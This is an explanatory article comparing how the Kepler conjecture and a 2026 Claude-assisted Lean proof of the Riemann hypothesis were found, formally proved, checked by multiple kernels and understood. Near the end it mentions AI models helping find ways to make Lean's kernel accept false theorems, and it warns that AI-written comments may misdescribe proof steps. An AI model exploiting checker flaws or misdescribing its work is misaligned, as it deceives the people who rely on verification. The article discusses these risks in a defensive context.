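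An AI model could instead learn what mathematicians find interesting from their papers. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that such predictions might become accurate, but point out that mathematicians' interests change. A model trained on today's judgements would tend to underrate a result whose importance mathematicians will recognise only in 30 years. Regular feedback from mathematicians would help, but it would take up some of the expert time the model was supposed to save. For now, such scores are safest where mistakes do little harm, as in Google DeepMind's proof search, which rates unfinished proofs partly for novelty to decide what to work on next.

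A score cannot determine who is responsible for a result. Kallel and El Louadi want journals to name the person who confirmed that a formal statement means what the paper claims, and to give that person credit and, where possible, pay. They also want developers to report how many problems they tried and who reviewed the statements. OKdiario reports that a declaration issued in Leiden in June 2026, supported by the International Mathematical Union, similarly calls for transparency, proper attribution, and human review and correction.

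## Two results followed through all three jobs: the Kepler conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, and computers finished checking a formal version 16 years later. Levent Alpöge released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Nobody could confirm either proof just by reading it. Hales and Ferguson understood their argument long before a machine could check it, but the Riemann proof passed machine checking before anyone understood all of it.

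### Kepler: the referees run out of energy

In 1611 Johannes Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the way greengrocers stack oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74%. Ruling out every other arrangement is hard because there are infinitely many. According to Hales, Adams and colleagues' *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), László Fejes Tóth found a strategy for a proof and later suggested using computers.

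In outline, the 1998 proof is by contradiction. If a denser packing existed, some ball in it would have neighbours crowded unusually tightly around it. A graph of points and lines records which neighbours are close together, and only finitely many graphs are candidates. One program lists these graphs, and further calculations show that none of them leads to a denser packing. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) describes the original proof as a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code.

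The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Hales's proof. After four years they said they were 99% sure it was correct, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* recounts. They had found no serious error but had no practical way to check all the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees couldn't certify the proof and never would, because they had run out of energy. The full proof came out only in 2006.

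### Flyspeck: eleven years to write a formal proof

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to produce a formal proof. He called it Flyspeck, which contains the letters F, P and K in order, for "formal proof of Kepler". The team had to write out the mathematical text in a formal language and get a kernel to accept the results of the programs.

Part of the calculation consists of *linear programs*, problems about lists of simple inequalities. Suppose one of the graphs would require two lengths x and y with x + 2y ≥ 9, x ≤ 3 and y ≤ 2. Doubling the last inequality and adding x ≤ 3 gives x + 2y ≤ 7, which contradicts the first inequality, so the graph is impossible. A real case has many more inequalities, and the difficulty is finding the number to multiply each one by. An ordinary solver called GLPK can find these multipliers. They are the certificate, and HOL Light only has to multiply and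 add.

Inequalities with squares and other curved functions take more work. To show that x² − x + 1 is positive for every x from 0 to 1, a program can bound each term separately. Since x² is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, the sum is at least 0, which doesn't prove that it is positive. If the program cuts the range in half, the same method gives lower bounds of 1/2 on the left half and 1/4 on the right, which proves the claim. Many of Flyspeck's inequalities have six variables, the edge lengths of a tetrahedron, and halving all six ranges once produces 64 pieces.

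Checking these inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud service. Checking the main part of the proof, which reduces the conjecture to three large computations, takes about five hours on a 2 GHz processor, according to Hales and colleagues.

In 2009 the project was using three proof assistants: HOL Light for the text, Coq for the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle for the graphs and linear programs. The team aimed to end up with one. When they finished in August 2014, they still needed two, because the proof that the list of graphs is complete remained in Isabelle. HOL Light took that result as an assumption, and somebody had to make sure that the assumption matched the Isabelle theorem because no kernel checked this.

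The formal proof also differs from the one the referees had read, because Hales had reorganised the argument into a more detailed "blueprint" for the project. The 2009 revision lists errors in the original text. Flyspeck therefore proved the conjecture without establishing that every page of the 1998 proof was right.

### Auditing the Kepler proof

The final theorem is short enough for an evaluator to read. In ordinary notation, it says that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

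number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + c × r².

A large ball of radius r has r³ times the volume of a small one, so dividing the inequality by r³ gives, on the left, roughly the share of the large ball that the small ones fill. The right-hand side becomes π/√18 + c/r. The term c/r allows for small balls that stick out at the edge, and it approaches zero as r grows. The inequality therefore shows that every packing has density at most π/√18, as Kepler claimed.

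Reading the theorem is only useful if HOL Light really proved what it displays. Mark Adams, who worked on Flyspeck, addressed this problem in *Flyspecking flyspeck* (2014). HOL Light follows Milner's design, so it discards each proof and leaves a sceptic with nothing to recheck. A project script might have added an axiom or changed how a symbol appears on screen. OCaml, the programming language that protects HOL Light's kernel, also had a loophole. At the time, it let a program alter text after creating it, including the name of a symbol in a theorem the kernel had already proved.

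Adams proposed recording every basic step that HOL Light takes and replaying the record in HOL Zero, a small proof assistant he had designed to be especially trustworthy. An auditor can then inspect the axioms, definitions and final theorem in HOL Zero without reading Flyspeck's scripts. This turns an LCF-style proof into the kind of certificate that Lean produces by default. However, Adams was part of the project he wanted to audit, and in 2014 an outsider who wanted a second check would have had to use his tools or build their own.

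### Riemann: what Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge wrote a four-page note on how he found the Riemann proof using an internal version of Claude. According to Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos*, the note lists 20 dated steps between 6 October and 16 November 2026.

He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where the problem comes down to counting the solutions of an equation. Stepanov's method constructs a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial's degree limits how many zeros it can have, counting repeats, so more repeats at each solution lower the limit on the number of solutions. For example, if a polynomial of degree 12 has a triple zero at every solution, there can be at most four solutions.

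Mathematicians find repeated zeros by taking derivatives, but whole numbers don't have derivatives. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces long passages of the note, in which Alpöge describes his substitute for derivatives. He chains together *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each link stands in for one repetition. Alpöge says that he guided the work to the right situation and that Claude then suggested a chain of about √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X.

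Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the proof as a conflict between divisibility and size. In the simplest version of such a conflict, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰ must be either 0 or at least 1,024 in size, so showing that it is smaller than 1,000 in size shows that it is 0. The real proof uses far more complicated objects, with links to elliptic curves.

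Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. In a footnote reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he conceded that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his description of them "might make zero sense". Such an admission would be a good reason to stop reading a prose paper, but it has no bearing on whether this theorem is true, because the checkers never used his description.

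In November the formal proof came first, unlike in August, when Claude proved its partial result about the zeros. According to Anthropic, Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman examined that earlier proof to understand it while Claude formalized it with another employee.

### Two days of checking

The release consists of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full the joint statement of 21 November, in which the Lean and Mathlib communities certify both the theorem's statement and its proof. They applied the four tests that Kevin Buzzard had set out on his blog eight days before the release: the theorem's statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof doesn't exploit a fault in Lean.

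Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same export, a 61.6-gigabyte plain-data record of the complete proof. The checkers ran on this export, so any hostile code in the source files couldn't interfere with them. To test whether this was a proof of the right theorem, the community wrote a small file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly when compared using Comparator and a similar function in the checker con-leche.

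Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public log of his own checks. The table shows how they stood on 22 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Rebuilding the project on a machine with no network connection | Same export, byte for byte |
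| Listing the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Official kernel, file by file | Accepted |
| Official kernel, complete export | Still running |
| nanoda, complete export | Accepted in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche, complete export | Accepted in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted, five files only after he raised a limit on computation |
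| Comparing the five main theorems with their target statements | All match |

The joint statement listed the official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, a day before Sutherland recorded his own run of that kernel as unfinished. Someone else may have completed a run sooner. This uncertainty matters little, because the same kernel had accepted every file separately and nanoda had accepted the whole export.

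The verdicts from con-leche and con-ron are stronger evidence because, according to the joint statement, each has been formally proved never to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is sound. This guarantee also protects against a possible flaw in Lean's logic, which would affect every ordinary kernel in the same way. ENTER.CO says nanoda has such a guarantee too, but the joint statement does not. Nanoda was one of the two kernels that had accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July.

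### Which theorem did they check?

Most of the evaluation of the statement took place before the proof existed. Other people had written Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`, and experts had vetted it, including the awkward case s = 1. A reader who still distrusts the thousands of lines behind Mathlib's zeta function can also examine what follows from the theorem. Sutherland tested whether he could use the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis.

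Some of these statements don't mention the zeta function at all. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if, for every whole number n ≥ 1,

sum of the divisors of n ≤ H + e^H × log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.3. Anyone who knows some school mathematics can read this inequality, so if a Lean proof derived it from Alpöge's theorem, a mistake in the definition of zeta would be unlikely.

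The release also covers a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for *Dirichlet L-functions*. These are variants of the zeta function that track how primes fall into different classes. One example is

1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …,

where a number gets a plus sign if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 4, a minus sign if it leaves remainder 3, and no term if it is even. The zeros of this function govern how evenly the primes divide between the two remainders. The theorem covers all such functions, for division by any number, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains, but not the wider families of L-functions for which mathematicians have made similar conjectures. The joint statement certifies only the classical hypothesis. For the generalized one, readers have to rely on Sutherland's comparison and on Rubinstein's explanation of what the formal theorems mean.

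On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to the zeta functions of some larger number systems. An independent check the next day found that the code compiles but uses three added axioms, which the company had disclosed. The axioms stand for published theorems that nobody has formalized yet. Root.cz points out that someone still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems. Until then the extension is conditional, and an error in one of the axioms could invalidate it.

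### From 17 million lines to six pages

Alpöge's note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. On 23 November he said the figure was a joke and apologised, but newspapers kept repeating it. He wrote of the code, "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

Outsiders had started a project called rh-trim to find out what the code contained. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that only one of the files had comments, and that the final argument made up just 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools for it, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems didn't use shortened the code by only about 8%, and the shortened version never compiled.

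On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions. One is compact, with about 76,000 lines excluding comments and blank lines, and the other is more readable, with about 300,000. Sernau described his method only briefly. He expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications that the boundaries between files had hidden, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed completely different arguments. The original took 21 hours to compile on a large rented machine, and the compact version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core computer.

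Claude wrote all of the new code, and no mathematician had read the whole compact version when it came out. This is fairly safe, because the five main theorems are unchanged and several kernels accepted the new proof. Rubinstein finished checking it on 26 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). But Claude also wrote the explanations in the readable version, and because kernels ignore comments, the code will still compile if an explanation misdescribes a step.

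The same caution applies to several accounts in ordinary mathematical prose:

- Rubinstein's draft, written with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini, had 265 pages on 22 November. It breaks the core argument into 15 steps, but some intermediate results still lacked a readable proof.
- The rh-lean-roadmap project published 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared a version with 1,155. AI models did much of the writing, and people have not fully reviewed either account.
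- On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans". MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) says that it extracts the logical core of the argument from Sernau's version and Rubinstein's draft.

Holtz's six-page account has to leave a great deal to other sources to be so short, so it does not replace the 76,000 lines. It may still be more useful to mathematicians, who can discuss it in a seminar. A recent precedent is the 49-page proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in OpenAI's October release. Within weeks, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed its argument to half a page, as Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* reports.

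Just after the announcement, Daniel Litt called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but said that no human understood it yet. In December James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, said that this was still the case. He was "super excited" to see a solution, but its origin in an AI model struck him as "slightly unsatisfying".

By contrast, Alessandro Maria Masullo can explain what he was trying to do at each point in his rival proof. He wrote the draft of more than 900 pages without AI, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's release, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Masullo says the manuscript has problems and is far from ready. Because it has no formal version, it needs the kind of refereeing that the Kepler proof got.

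### The Clay prize

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Under its rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. On 22 November the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved. A file on a personal website probably doesn't count as a qualifying publication, so the two-year wait may not have started. Even a paper published in December 2026 could not win the prize before December 2028.

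The institute's president, Martin Bridson, called the proof "an announcement of historic significance", but also told the BBC that the rules came from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports both remarks. The rules were designed for prose proofs, in which an error can stay hidden for years, and a waiting period gives readers time to find it. Two more years will add little certainty about a theorem whose formal proof many kernels have accepted, but they would give people time to understand the argument and agree on who deserves credit.

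### Where the time went

| | Kepler conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the argument | Hales and Ferguson, by 1998 | Alpöge and Claude, about six weeks |
| Writing the formal proof | A team of people, January 2003 to August 2014 | Alpöge and Claude, finished by the release on 20 November |
| Running the checkers | About 5 hours for the main part, about 5,000 processor-hours for the curved inequalities | Minutes to days, depending on the checker |
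| Judging the formal statement | The project wrote its own statement, and Adams proposed an independent audit | Mathlib already had a vetted statement |
| Understanding the argument | The authors understood it from the start | Still in progress in December 2026 |

The bottleneck in the Kepler case was writing a formal proof that a kernel could read, which is a generator's job. That took eleven years, while computers could check the finished proof in days. Checking can look like the bottleneck because the referees spent four years on it and gave up. Claude wrote the formal proof for the Riemann hypothesis in weeks, and understanding the result became the slowest part. It is too early to say how long that will take, because Holtz's note appeared only twelve days after the release.

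Checking the Riemann proof took surprisingly little computation for its length. Xataka reports that nanoda ran on 80 threads, so its 28-minute run used at most about 37 processor-hours, less than 1% of what Flyspeck's inequalities needed. Those inequalities involve a huge amount of arithmetic, which is slow in HOL Light, while the Riemann proof consists mainly of abstract arguments.

By 2026 people also had safeguards that the Flyspeck team lacked. Anyone could export the complete Riemann proof and run it through several kernels without first building a tool like Adams's. Two of the checkers had correctness proofs. Comparator could check that the theorem matched a statement the generator hadn't written. The whole argument was in one system, so nobody had to transfer an assumption from another proof assistant by hand.

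Some of these precautions would have mattered less in 2014. Flyspeck's contributors wrote their scripts for colleagues to read and were unlikely to hide an attack on OCaml in them. The Riemann proof came from an AI model, months after other models had helped find several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false theorem. Hales could answer a referee's question about almost any step of his proof, while Alpöge, by his own account, could not yet do so for the parts that Claude had worked out.
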